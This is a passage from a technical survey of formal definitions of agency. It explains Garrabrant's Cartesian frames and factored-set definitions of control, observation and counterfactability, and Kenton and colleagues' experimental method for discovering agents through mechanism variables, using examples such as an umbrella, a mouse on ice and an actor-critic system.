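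Each row is a complete policy. A person who leaves without looking at the weather has only the rows "umbrella" and "none". All four rows nevertheless have the same status in the frame. "Suit the weather" and "defy the weather" can be described as combinations of "umbrella" and "none", but "umbrella" can equally be described as suiting the weather if it rains and defying it if the sun shines.

The table resembles the payoff table of a two-player game, with worlds in place of payoffs. Game theorists also draw games as trees, which show the order of moves and what each player knows when they move. Turning a tree into a table discards this information. Garrabrant wants to recover as much of it as possible from the table alone, by looking at which combinations of options lead to the same world.

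### Control and observation

An event is a set of worlds, such as the two in which it rains. Garrabrant defines four things an agent can do with an event S:

- It can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It observes S if, for any two rows a and b, there is a row that matches a wherever its own result is in S and matches b wherever its own result is outside S.

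In the umbrella example, six events contain exactly two worlds. The person controls four of them: carrying an umbrella, not carrying one, suiting the weather and defying it. The person observes the other two, rain and sun. For instance, combining "umbrella" in the rain with "none" in the sun gives "umbrella if rain", which is one of the rows. A person who leaves without looking lacks this row, so they do not observe rain. They also control only whether they carry an umbrella, and can no longer guarantee that they suit the weather.

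No agent can both control and observe the same event, as long as the environment has at least one option. If the person could observe whether they carry an umbrella, they would have a policy of leaving it at home if they carry it and carrying it if they leave it at home. In general, if an agent controls S, some row a is entirely outside S and some row b is entirely inside S. To observe S as well, the agent would need a row that matches a wherever its result is in S and matches b wherever its result is outside S. No result can meet this requirement, because every entry of a is outside S and every entry of b is inside S.

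The same argument shows that an agent cannot observe anything that its choice affects in even one column, so each column must lie entirely inside an observable event or entirely outside it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. For the person who does not look, each column is still entirely rainy or entirely sunny, but the frame has no rows for choices that depend on the weather. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this result, because whatever an agent observes must come before whatever it controls.

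An agent "observes" an event here if it can make its choice depend on that event, which is not quite the same as seeing it. A powerless bystander with only one row observes every event, since every conditional policy is equivalent to that row. An agent that can pick any of the four worlds, in an environment with a single option, controls every event except the impossible one and the certain one, and observes only those two. It seems odd to say that the bystander sees everything and the other agent sees nothing. Garrabrant replies that in a theory built on choices, the closest thing to an input is something an agent can condition its choices on.

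Suppose the environment also has a third option, a column in which every entry is a world where a meteor destroys the Earth before the person is born. Every event the person can ensure now includes the meteor world, and every event they can prevent excludes it, so they control nothing. They can still ensure that they carry an umbrella if no meteor strikes. They also count as observing whether the meteor strikes, although they never exist in the world where it does. Deleting the meteor column, which Garrabrant calls "assuming" that there is no meteor, restores their control over whether they carry an umbrella.

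### Acts in decision theory

Decision theorists have long used tables of this kind, mainly to determine which row is best. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) instead study the acts themselves. They think their approach fits well with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Carrying an umbrella is an act in this sense and also an event that the person can ensure.

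The statistician Leonard Savage raised a problem about how finely a table describes the world. People make decisions in "small worlds", which contain only the states, acts and outcomes they have thought of. Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in a small world would still be best in a larger, more detailed one. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a way to move between the two levels, though they do not solve this problem.

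In one example, an agent can ask for chocolate or not, and otherwise gets whatever fruit there is. The fruit is an apple or an orange, and chocolate may or may not be available, so the environment has four options. Suppose the agent enjoys either fruit equally and chocolate more. If we replace each outcome with the agent's enjoyment of it, the columns for apples and oranges become identical. Removing duplicates leaves two columns, with and without chocolate. Two frames count as equivalent if they become the same once we remove duplicate rows and columns.

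A morphism from a frame C to a frame D describes a way of using one agent in place of another. It consists of a function g from the options of C's agent to those of D's agent, and a function h from the options of D's environment to those of C's environment. For every option a of C's agent and every option f of D's environment, combining a with h(f) in C must give the same world as combining g(a) with f in D. This condition is written a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, where · and ⋆ are the functions of C and D. For example, there is a morphism from the frame of the person who doesn't look at the weather to the frame of the person who does, because every option of the first person is also an option of the second. With these morphisms, Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians study as a generalisation of matrices, algebras and ordered sets. Existing mathematics on Chu spaces therefore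 applies to Cartesian frames, including operations that correspond to those of linear logic.

### Agents within agents

Cartesian frames can represent a company, its sales department and an assistant in that department as agents at once, whereas standard game theory divides the world into separate players and does not represent one player as part of another. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two ways of being a subagent.

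An additive subagent faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options. A person who doesn't look at the weather is an additive subagent of the person who does, as is anyone who has committed to a subset of their earlier options. A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team, for whom the rest of the team is part of the environment. "Cartesian Frames" proves that every subagent combines the two relations, in that it is a member of a team and that team is the original agent after a commitment.

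The person with the umbrella can also be such a team. One member decides what to do if it rains, and the other decides what to do if it is sunny. The member responsible for rain has this frame:

| | Rain | Sun, and the other member takes the umbrella | Sun, and the other member leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella if it rains** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |
| **None if it rains** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |

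The two rows differ only in the rain column, so this member is powerless when the sun shines. Garrabrant proves that an agent observes the weather exactly when it is equivalent to a team in which one member is powerless without rain and the other is powerless without sun. (A reader who checked the proofs found that this can fail if an agent has no options at all, and confirmed that an exception for that case repairs it.)

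Another equivalent definition divides the agent into one part that can assume it will rain and another that can assume it will be sunny, and each part ignores the worlds where its assumption is false. In the team version, those worlds still exist, but the member's choice makes no difference to them. Garrabrant prefers the team version because it also works for approximate observation, where a choice may slightly affect worlds in which the agent did not make the observation.

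Cartesian frames have no built-in time order, but Garrabrant reconstructs one by moving past choices into the environment. Suppose Alice and Bob play chess and Alice moves first. Her options are policies for the whole game. At the start she does not observe Bob's first move, because her own first move cannot depend on it. Once we treat her first move as part of the environment, she can condition all her remaining choices on Bob's first move, so she observes it. As the game goes on, she loses control over her earlier moves and gains observations of Bob's. Garrabrant later concluded that frames mostly fail to capture time and that factored spaces capture it better.

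### Observation in a factored space

Two factors, with a function from their combinations to a set of outcomes, already amount to a Cartesian frame. The only thing missing is a label that marks one factor as the agent and the other as the environment. To represent observation in the umbrella example, we need three binary factors: the person's action if it rains, their action if it is sunny, and the weather. These give eight worlds:

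| Action if rain | Action if sun | Weather | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | umbrella | rain | umbrella, rain |
| umbrella | umbrella | sun | umbrella, sun |
| umbrella | none | rain | umbrella, rain |
| umbrella | none | sun | no umbrella, sun |
| none | umbrella | rain | no umbrella, rain |
| none | umbrella | sun | umbrella, sun |
| none | none | rain | no umbrella, rain |
| none | none | sun | no umbrella, sun |

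The last column is a partition, W, whose four parts are the four worlds of the original frame. It includes the weather and what the person actually did, but not what they would have done in different weather. In general, W stands for everything the agent cares about.

Let A be a partition that represents an agent's options, and let E be an event. Garrabrant says that A observes E with respect to W if two conditions hold:

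1. A is structurally independent of whether E holds (their histories share no factor).
2. A is structurally independent of W given that E does not hold.

Condition 1 ensures that the choice cannot affect whether E holds. Condition 2 ensures that if E is false, the choice affects nothing the agent cares about. An agent that meets both conditions can safely choose as if E were true. The definition does not require E to be true, so the action planned for rain can count as observing rain even on a sunny day.

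The history of "action if rain" is that factor alone, and the history of the weather is the weather factor alone. These histories do not overlap, so condition 1 holds. Given that it is sunny, W depends only on "action if sun", which does not overlap with "action if rain", so condition 2 also holds.

The person's whole policy, which combines both actions, does not observe the event of rain. It violates condition 2 because part of it determines whether they carry an umbrella on a sunny day. Garrabrant therefore uses a separate definition for observing a variable. A observes a variable X if A is structurally independent of X and we can divide A into parts, one for each value of X, such that each part makes no difference to W when X has a value other than its own. Here the parts are "action if rain" and "action if sun", so the policy observes the weather.

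The definition also gives the right answer for the person who does not look. This person's only choice is a binary factor, "umbrella" or "none". If we write a two-part partition as a combination of coarser or equal partitions, at least one of them must be the original partition. That partition would affect what happens in both kinds of weather, so the person does not observe the weather.

### Two cases that look like observation

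In Newcomb's problem, a highly reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only the large box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. In the usual version the agent cannot see inside the large box, but in Gary Drescher's version both boxes are transparent.

Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent that sees the million does not observe that the large box is full, so it would be wrong to reason that the money is there regardless and that taking both boxes therefore yields another $1,000. The two factors here are what the agent would do if the large box were full and what it would do if the box were empty. A perfect predictor fills the large box exactly when the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. Whether the box is full then has the same history as "action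 if full", so condition 1 fails. Condition 2 does hold for "action if full". If the box is empty, the agent must be one that would have taken both boxes on seeing it full, so "action if full" has only one possible value and cannot affect anything.

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging violates condition 2 instead. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's choice of whether to pay on tails does not affect the coin, so condition 1 holds. But if the coin lands heads, this choice determines whether the agent receives $10,000, so condition 2 fails.

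Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while one that would refuse expects to gain nothing. After tails, paying costs $100. The definition does not determine which calculation should guide the agent, but it does show that an agent that ignores the possibility of heads leaves out something that depends on its choice.

### When a counterfactual has a definite answer

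Suppose it is sunny and the person, whose policy is "umbrella if rain", has left the umbrella at home. Asking what would have happened if they had carried it is ambiguous, because we could change either the weather, which gives a world with an umbrella and rain, or what the person does when it is sunny, which gives a world with an umbrella and sun.

Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if its value determines every factor in its history. The person's complete policy is counterfactable because it determines both of the factors it depends on. To ask what would have happened under another policy, we change those two factors and keep the weather fixed. Whether the person carries an umbrella is not counterfactable, because it depends on all three factors but does not determine them.

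This standard is demanding, so there is also a relative version. A partition X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the factors in X's history are structurally independent of W. In the earlier example of two bits, their mean, and a variable equal to the mean plus noise, the mean is not counterfactable, because a mean of one half does not determine which bit is 1. It is still counterfactable relative to the noisy variable, because either way of producing a mean of one half has the same effect on that variable.

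Garrabrant later used this idea to compare the two main schools of decision theory. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect after learning that it occurred, whereas causal decision theory evaluates it by the results of intervening to bring it about.

On Garrabrant's account, both theories replace "the person carries an umbrella" with a more specific event that is counterfactable. The evidential theory randomly selects a world in which the person carries an umbrella, using each world's probability conditional on their carrying one. The causal theory selects the event that they would carry one whatever the weather. The theories can disagree because they choose the more specific event differently, but they always agree if every option is already counterfactable, as the four complete policies are.

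Garrabrant thinks neither theory fills in the detail correctly in general. Two people with similar psychologies facing each other in a prisoner's dilemma share some, but not all, of the reasoning behind their decisions. The right event to change would depend on how each of them reaches a decision, and Garrabrant offers no general way to identify that event.

A reader objected that the history of any real event includes nearly everything on Earth that came before it, so a counterfactable event would have to describe almost the whole world. For example, we cannot easily imagine a snowstorm in Vermont last night while keeping the previous day's weather as it was. Garrabrant offered three replies. We can condition on what happened before the decision, which makes the remaining histories much smaller. We can also use a coarse description of the world, or treat counterfactability as a matter of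 degree and add detail to an event until it nearly meets the definition.

### Agency as time travel

Ordinary planning seems to reverse cause and effect, as Newcomb's problem does, but it doesn't require an unusual predictor. In *Saving Time*, a 2021 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Garrabrant gives the short definition "agency is time travel". An agent models what its possible actions would lead to and chooses between them on that basis, so in this sense the later consequences cause the earlier action. Learning and commitment also depend on the order of time, and Garrabrant compares the passage of time to "a ritual in which opportunities are destroyed and knowledge is created".

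Since the action also causes the consequences, this is the apparent loop mentioned in the previous section. One could try to avoid it by distinguishing physical time from "logical" time. In physical time, the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the boxes before the agent chooses, but in logical time the choice comes first. MIRI's essay accepts that there may be several kinds of time but gives a case where distinguishing them does not remove the loop. Two programs that can read each other's code play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. By an argument based on Löb's theorem, both do cooperate, and each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

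Garrabrant hopes to remove all these loops in the way already outlined for planning, by putting a coarse description before the detailed one:

| Case | What comes first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | a coarse model of the effects | the decision, and then the actual effects |
| Newcomb's problem | a coarse model of the agent's choice | the filling of the boxes |
| Programs that read each other's code | an abstract proof that they cooperate | the detailed running of both programs |

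Causal graphs do not easily allow a coarse description to come before a detailed one. The coarse variable is a function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse. If we put the coarse variable first instead, we can still add an identical copy of it after the detailed variable, and nothing in the graph determines which copy is the real one. This problem does not arise in a factored space, because two variables with the same partition are the same variable, and a coarser variable never comes later than a finer one.

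In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan (2021) asked how this could work for a Go player. If the player's model is a function of what will happen, arrows seem to run from the future to the model, from the model to the move, and from the move to the future. Garrabrant replied that the first arrow points the wrong way. If there were any arrows, it would make more sense to draw one from the coarse model to what actually happens.

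Filan also pointed out that predictions can be wrong, and a wrong prediction is not a function of the outcome. Readers of the essay made the same objection, and one gave the example of a trading program with a faulty formula. Such a program acts on its record of the past and its errors, not on the future. Garrabrant agreed that a person's model is not strictly a function of reality. Two calculators are not perfectly linked either, but they effectively are in a sufficiently coarse description of the situation, and Garrabrant considers such descriptions useful. This is a reasonable defence of the approach as an idealisation, but it limits the approach to agents whose predictions are mostly accurate, even though an agent that predicts badly still acts for the sake of what it expects.

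Filan asked what detail a perfect prediction leaves out in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and Garrabrant conceded that it leaves out nothing. A single variable, what the agent does, then influences both the predictor and the agent's later action. Coarse models become necessary when the agent can also see a prediction of itself, because it could then do the opposite of the prediction. The agent also cannot contain a complete simulation of its own computation, since the simulation would be part of that computation. It can contain only some abstract facts about what it will do.

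Another difficulty follows from the definition of a history. If a coarse model comes strictly before a decision, the decision depends on at least one factor that the model does not. Changing only that factor cannot change the model or, if the model is a function of the actual outcome, that part of the outcome. For example, if "White wins" is such a model and comes before White's move, a factor that affects the move but not the model cannot affect whether White wins. But someone planning normally compares several possible outcomes, most of which never happen, and a model of something that never happens is not a coarse version of what does. The proposal therefore seems better suited to correct predictions of a decision than to comparing alternatives.

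This notion of "before" may also be too weak, because it does not show who influenced whom. In one critic's example, Alice looks inside three envelopes and Bob looks inside ten, including Alice's three. Alice might tell Bob what she saw, Bob might tell Alice, or each might look separately. In all three cases, Alice's knowledge counts as strictly before Bob's because it depends on fewer factors. Garrabrant regards the missing direction of influence as the main philosophical difference from Pearl's approach. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant holds that there is nothing real about a variable beyond its information content, so it makes no sense to ask which of two identical copies another variable depends on. The loss is considerable for someone trying to find an agent, since it matters whether a system responds to the world or merely shares information with it.

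### What the theory takes for granted

These definitions specify what an agent can control and observe once someone has identified the agent, but not how to identify it. If we transpose the umbrella table, the weather becomes the agent, with rain and sun as its options, and it controls which of them occurs. Garrabrant treats this symmetry between agent and environment as a key feature of the theory and does not claim that every row player should be called an agent.

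The problem is clearer with a thermostat, where cold and warm weather replace rain and sun, and running a heater replaces carrying an umbrella. The three factors are the same as in the earlier model of the cold room, and "heater if cold" observes the cold in the same sense as "action if rain" observes rain. This is true even if the heater is stuck on, because the definition depends on the responses the model allows, not on the heater's actual response. One reader made the same point with the Earth's atmosphere, chosen because nobody should regard it as an agent. Its "options" are to trap sunlight or not, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. If the possible worlds are hot, neutral and cool, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot.

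Cartesian frames also assume that the agent is free to choose. Another reader asked where this freedom lies if prior causes determine everything. The formalism leaves this question open, since a frame represents a situation as it looks to someone who is deciding. A frame therefore cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws, under which the agent would have only one row. The difficulty about Emmy, whose action is just another fact about the world, remains.

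A related objection is that the worlds of an interesting frame may have been chosen to suit a particular agent. If every combination of options led to a different world, the frame would only record who chose what, so in interesting frames some combinations lead to the same world. The laws of physics, at the smallest scale, do not merge different states into one, so the worlds of such a frame must be coarse descriptions. The critic wondered why one would keep the same descriptions when comparing different agents if they might have been chosen to suit one of them, and guessed that the purpose was to study subagents.

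Finally, nothing in a frame represents a goal. Garrabrant explicitly sets aside both what the agent does and what it should do. One can add numbers for how much an agent likes each world, as Garrabrant and colleagues do for a driver choosing a route:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The country road is better than the highway in any weather. Whether it is better than the seaside road depends on how likely the sun is, and the paper leaves adding probabilities to the theory to later work. Garrabrant's work on counterfactable events includes a probability distribution and a utility function, and defines the best option as the one with the highest expected utility. But the modeller has to supply the utility function. The same four policies and the same weather would fit someone who wants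 to stay dry or someone who wants to get wet.

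## Agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, someone who carries an umbrella to stay dry would leave it at home if umbrellas funneled rain onto the person underneath. The price-setting firm would also adapt in this way, but the rock in the pipe would not, so only the firm counts as an agent.

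Kenton and colleagues also turn the definition into a series of experiments. A modeller still has to choose the variables, but the experiments determine which of them are decisions and which are utilities. Earlier proposals lacked such a method. Alex Flint, for example, defined an optimising system as a part of the world that reliably moves towards a small set of target states. Kenton and colleagues object that this does not show which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment.

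### Mechanism variables

In an ordinary causal model, the function that computes a variable from its parents is fixed. Kenton and colleagues represent each of these functions with a mechanism variable, whose value specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its parents.

For the mouse on the ice, they treat the footing and the cheese's place as background randomness. The graph of ordinary variables is then D → X → U, from choice to position to utility, and there are three mechanisms:

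| Ordinary variable | Mechanism | Original value |
|---|---|---|
| D, the direction the mouse chooses | the mouse's policy | go right |
| X, the square where it ends up | p, the probability that it reaches the square it chose | 0.75 |
| U, whether it gets the cheese | q, the probability that the cheese is on the right | 0.9 |

An arrow runs from each mechanism to its own variable. Arrows can also run between mechanisms, and these reveal agency. A mouse that knows how slippery the ice is (p) and where the cheese tends to be (q) will choose its policy accordingly, so arrows run from p and q to the policy. No arrows run into p or q, because neither the ice nor the cheese adapts to anything.

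The statistician Philip Dawid introduced similar variables in 2002, but did not study links between them. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses such links to model how players choose their policies. Each decision has a rationality relation, which assigns a set of policies the agent may adopt to every setting of the other mechanisms. If the agent always plays a best response, the set contains the policies with the highest expected utility. Several policies can tie. For example, both directions are equally good for a mouse on ice so slippery that p = 0.5. A looser relation can describe agents that settle for a nearly optimal policy.

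With several agents, the arrows between mechanisms can form loops, although the arrows between ordinary variables cannot in this framework. If two firms compete, for instance, each firm's pricing policy responds to the other's. An equilibrium is a setting of the mechanisms that satisfies every relation at once, and a game may have one, several or none.

These arrows also give a precise meaning to Garrabrant's idea that agency is time travel. The mouse's choice affects its position and then its utility, but the arrow between the corresponding mechanisms runs the other way, from q to the policy. The mouse can learn q before it chooses, because q is a standing fact about its surroundings, so nothing travels backwards in time.

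### Changes an agent can and cannot learn of

An agent can adapt only to changes it knows about, so Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. Pre-policy interventions change a mechanism before the agents choose their policies, so the agents can take the change into account. Post-policy interventions directly change an ordinary variable after the agents have chosen, and the agents keep their policies even if these no longer make sense.

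Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone puts the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and that the mouse can learn only from earlier rounds. Roughening the ice for every round changes p, so the mouse can notice and adjust its policy. Moving the mouse to the left square in one round changes only X, and this happens too late for the mouse to adjust. An experimenter measures a mechanism by watching many rounds after the mouse has finished learning.

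Repetition also explains where the arrows between mechanisms come from. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and collects a payout, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Its policy in round two depends on which machine it picked in round one and what it won, so the payout rates influence the later policy through the earlier payout. If we leave the choice and payout of round one out of the graph, this path becomes a direct arrow from the payout rates to the policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives a graph with one choice, one payout and an arrow from the payout's mechanism to the policy.

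An intervention can also be visible to some agents and hidden from others, as when a regulator warns one firm about a new tax but not its competitor. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to these cases by letting each agent base its decisions on the interventions it can see.

### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 constructs the graph. An experimenter tests for an arrow from one variable to another by holding all the other variables fixed, varying the possible cause, and checking whether the distribution of the possible effect changes. Because the other variables are fixed, any influence the test detects is direct.

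In the mouse example, going right leads to the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and going left with the remaining probability. Varying p and q one at a time gives these results:

| p | q | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
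| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

The mouse switches from going right to going left if the cheese is now usually on the left instead of the right and the ice is unchanged. It also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. The algorithm therefore draws arrows from both p and q to the policy.

These two arrows do not have the same significance. The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, but cares about slipping only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues define terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

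1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when the variables that W directly affects stop depending on W.
2. V's mechanism no longer responds when the variables that V directly affects stop depending on V.

The experimenter has to cut these connections by changing mechanisms, so that any agent can learn of the cut. The arrow from q to the policy passes both tests. U affects no other variable, so it has no outgoing connections to cut. Setting p to 0.5 makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, so the mouse has no reason to respond to q. The arrow from p to the policy fails because setting q to 0.5 makes utility independent of position, so the mouse has no reason to respond to p.

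Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to identify agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the edges point. In the mouse example, the only terminal edge runs from q to the policy, so D is a decision, U is its utility and X is a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, the system contains no agents and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

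The procedure also distinguishes what an agent knows about a situation in general from what it observes on a particular occasion. In one example, a human can override a learning system's decisions. The system's policy should account for how the overriding works, so an arrow runs from that mechanism to the policy. But the system does not observe whether the human has overridden a particular decision, so there is no information link.

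Running all these experiments would be laborious. In a comment on the online post announcing the paper, a member of Kenton's team guessed that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test does grow that way, but for each pair the algorithm may also have to try every combination of the other variables' values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The paper mentions faster methods that require extra assumptions.

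### What the theorem assumes and proves

Algorithm 2 can find a decision under fairly weak conditions. The graph must include a utility of the agent, or something on the way to it, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change mechanisms in ways that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond. Under these conditions the algorithm may still label something a decision that is not one. To guarantee a completely correct graph, Kenton and colleagues make five assumptions:

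1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, when we link each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it leads to.
2. However the experimenter sets the mechanisms, every agent chooses the best policy available in every situation, including situations that would never arise.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
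4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function.

If a game satisfies these assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers its graph exactly (their Theorem 1), including which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each of these belongs to.

For each decision D that leads to a utility U, the proof constructs an experiment. The experimenter makes every variable on the path from D to U copy the one before it, so that U equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1. The agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the last step, the agent switches to 0. Its policy therefore responds to U's mechanism, even if nothing downstream depends on U. If D no longer affects anything, all policies are equally good, and the agent's fixed order of preference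 keeps it from switching. The arrow from U's mechanism to the policy is therefore terminal.

If W is not a utility, changing its mechanism cannot alter anyone's expected utility once the variables downstream of W stop depending on it. No policy responds, so no terminal edge leaves W's mechanism. By assumption, no terminal edge enters the mechanism of a variable that is not a decision. The terminal edges therefore connect each decision to exactly those of its agent's utilities that are downstream of it. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate group, so the algorithm assigns them correctly.

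The theorem starts from a game whose decisions and utilities already have labels, and shows that experiments can recover these labels. It does not show that adaptation is the right criterion for agency. The fourth assumption rules out false positives by stipulation, and the second is unrealistic for mice and people, who often choose badly. Kenton et al. qualify the claim in the abstract of the later journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, which describes discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

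A third algorithm works in the opposite direction and predicts from a game graph which changes an agent should respond to. It uses Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's test, under which a variable V matters to a decision if a new parent added to V would be d-connected to the agent's utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and what the agent observes. For the mouse, both position and utility pass the test.

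Hammond and colleagues show that more mechanisms can matter if agents only have to play best responses to one another. A policy can then be a best response even if it would be foolish in situations that never occur, so anything that affects which situations occur can change the set of best responses.

### An actor and a critic

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. One component, the actor, chooses an action A. Another, the critic, supplies a table Q of the predicted reward for each action. The action affects the state S of the environment, which determines the actual reward R. The actor's utility Y is the predicted reward for its action, Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is correct.

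Suppose one action earns a reward of 3 and another earns 5, and the critic predicts both correctly, so the actor chooses the action worth 5. If we swap the rewards but hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor makes the same choice, which now earns 3. If we let the critic adapt, it corrects its predictions and the actor switches actions. The graph therefore has an edge from the mechanism of S to the critic's policy but none from the mechanism of S to the actor's policy, which responds only through the critic. One terminal edge runs from the mechanism of Y to the actor's policy and another from the mechanism of W to the critic's policy. Since nothing connects these two terminal edges, Algorithm 2 finds two agents.

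This result bears on a puzzle raised by the researcher Paul Christiano, who noted that one could plausibly draw the same system with the critic as its only agent. Under a standard criterion, a single agent has an incentive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. Neither the state nor the reward lies on such a path in the critic-only diagram, which would imply that the system is not trying to influence either. Yet the system as a whole clearly learns to obtain rewards. The experiments show that the critic-only diagram is wrong because it omits the actor's decision. The correct diagram has more than one agent, so the single-agent criterion does not apply to it, and Kenton and colleagues leave a multi-agent version to future work.

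They also suggest a coarser description of the system, with one agent whose action affects the state and whose utility is the reward. They do not prove that this description is valid, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) does. The proof uses causal abstraction, which requires that intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome into coarse terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model. The one-agent model of the actor and critic meets this requirement, and its combined agent always chooses a policy that maximises the actual reward. Two agents at one level of detail can therefore be a single agent at another. A reader of the online post had independently proposed a similar single-agent model, in which the critic is part of the mechanism that produces the actor's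 decision.

### Agents the method merges or misses

Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about separate, connected groups the most restrictive of the five, and they show two ways the method fails without it.

The method merges agents that share a utility. In an assistance game, a human and a robot both want to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them, so the robot must infer them from the human's actions. Algorithm 1 produces the right mechanism graph for this game, but Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent because they have terminal edges from the same utility. Kenton and colleagues suggest using memory to distinguish such agents. Under a condition called sufficient recall, the arrows between a single agent's policies form no loops, so a loop could indicate that the algorithm has merged several agents.

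The method also misses agents whose decisions do not lead to their own utility. Suppose Alice's decision affects only Bob's utility, and Bob's affects only Alice's. Bob adapts his policy to Alice's, so Alice could benefit from a different policy, much as a shop can benefit from a reputation for generous refunds. But no path of ordinary variables leads from Alice's decision to her utility, and the assumptions rule out choosing a policy for its effect on other people's policies. The algorithm therefore classifies Alice's decision and her utility as chance variables. This is a serious gap because people often act to influence how others treat them. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use such influence.

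### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

The rock is not an agent by this definition. Definitions based on how well a goal compresses a record of behaviour could count it as one, which illustrates one of Kenton and colleagues' objections to them. People normally are agents, because they usually change their behaviour when someone tells them that their actions have new consequences.

An existing thermostat is not an agent, because its rule for turning the heater on at a given temperature does not depend on what the heater does. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the modified heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat policies from reinforcement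 learning the same way. The training process adapts to the environment, but a policy that no longer learns generally does not, so it is an agent only in combination with its training. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A problem with this reply is that almost anything can become part of an agent if we include enough of its history. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, then the rock and the plumber's choice together adapt to the pipe's width. A reader of the online post also objected that most people think of agents as physical objects, not as objects combined with the processes that made them. Another reader asked about a spinal reflex and an ant that fights to defend its queen. One of Kenton and colleagues compared both to the thermostat, because evolution would have produced different reflexes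 in a different world. In the same reply, they distinguished "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves, from systems that inherit their agency. Under this distinction, humans would be proper agents and ants probably would not.

*Agency from a causal perspective*, the later post that introduced Mr Jones, applies the term "agent" more readily to trained systems. Its examples of agents include policies from reinforcement learning and the characters that language models play.

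Kenton and colleagues do not discuss whether a fixed model counts as an agent if it changes its behaviour when told about a change. Their definitions suggest an answer, though this is an inference, not a result from the paper. Suppose a fixed program steers a toy mouse and receives a note with the current values of p and q. If the graph includes the note as an ordinary variable, the program's policy is a fixed table that gives a direction for each possible note. A change in q alters the note and the direction but not the table, so by their definitions the program is not an agent.

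If the graph leaves out the note, the program's policy is the direction it tends to choose, and this does respond to q. Whether the program is an agent then depends on what it does when p is 0.5 and its choice makes no difference. If it still goes left whenever q is low, its response to q does not depend on the consequences, so the arrow is not terminal. If it instead falls back on a default direction, the arrow is terminal and the program counts as an agent. Whether a fixed language model that adapts to its prompt counts as an agent would likewise depend on whether the graph includes the prompt and whether the model stops adapting when its actions have no effect.

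### Agents and independent mechanisms

Many methods of causal inference assume that mechanisms are independent. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states this principle by describing the process that generates a system's variables as "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". For example, air temperature depends on altitude. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere.

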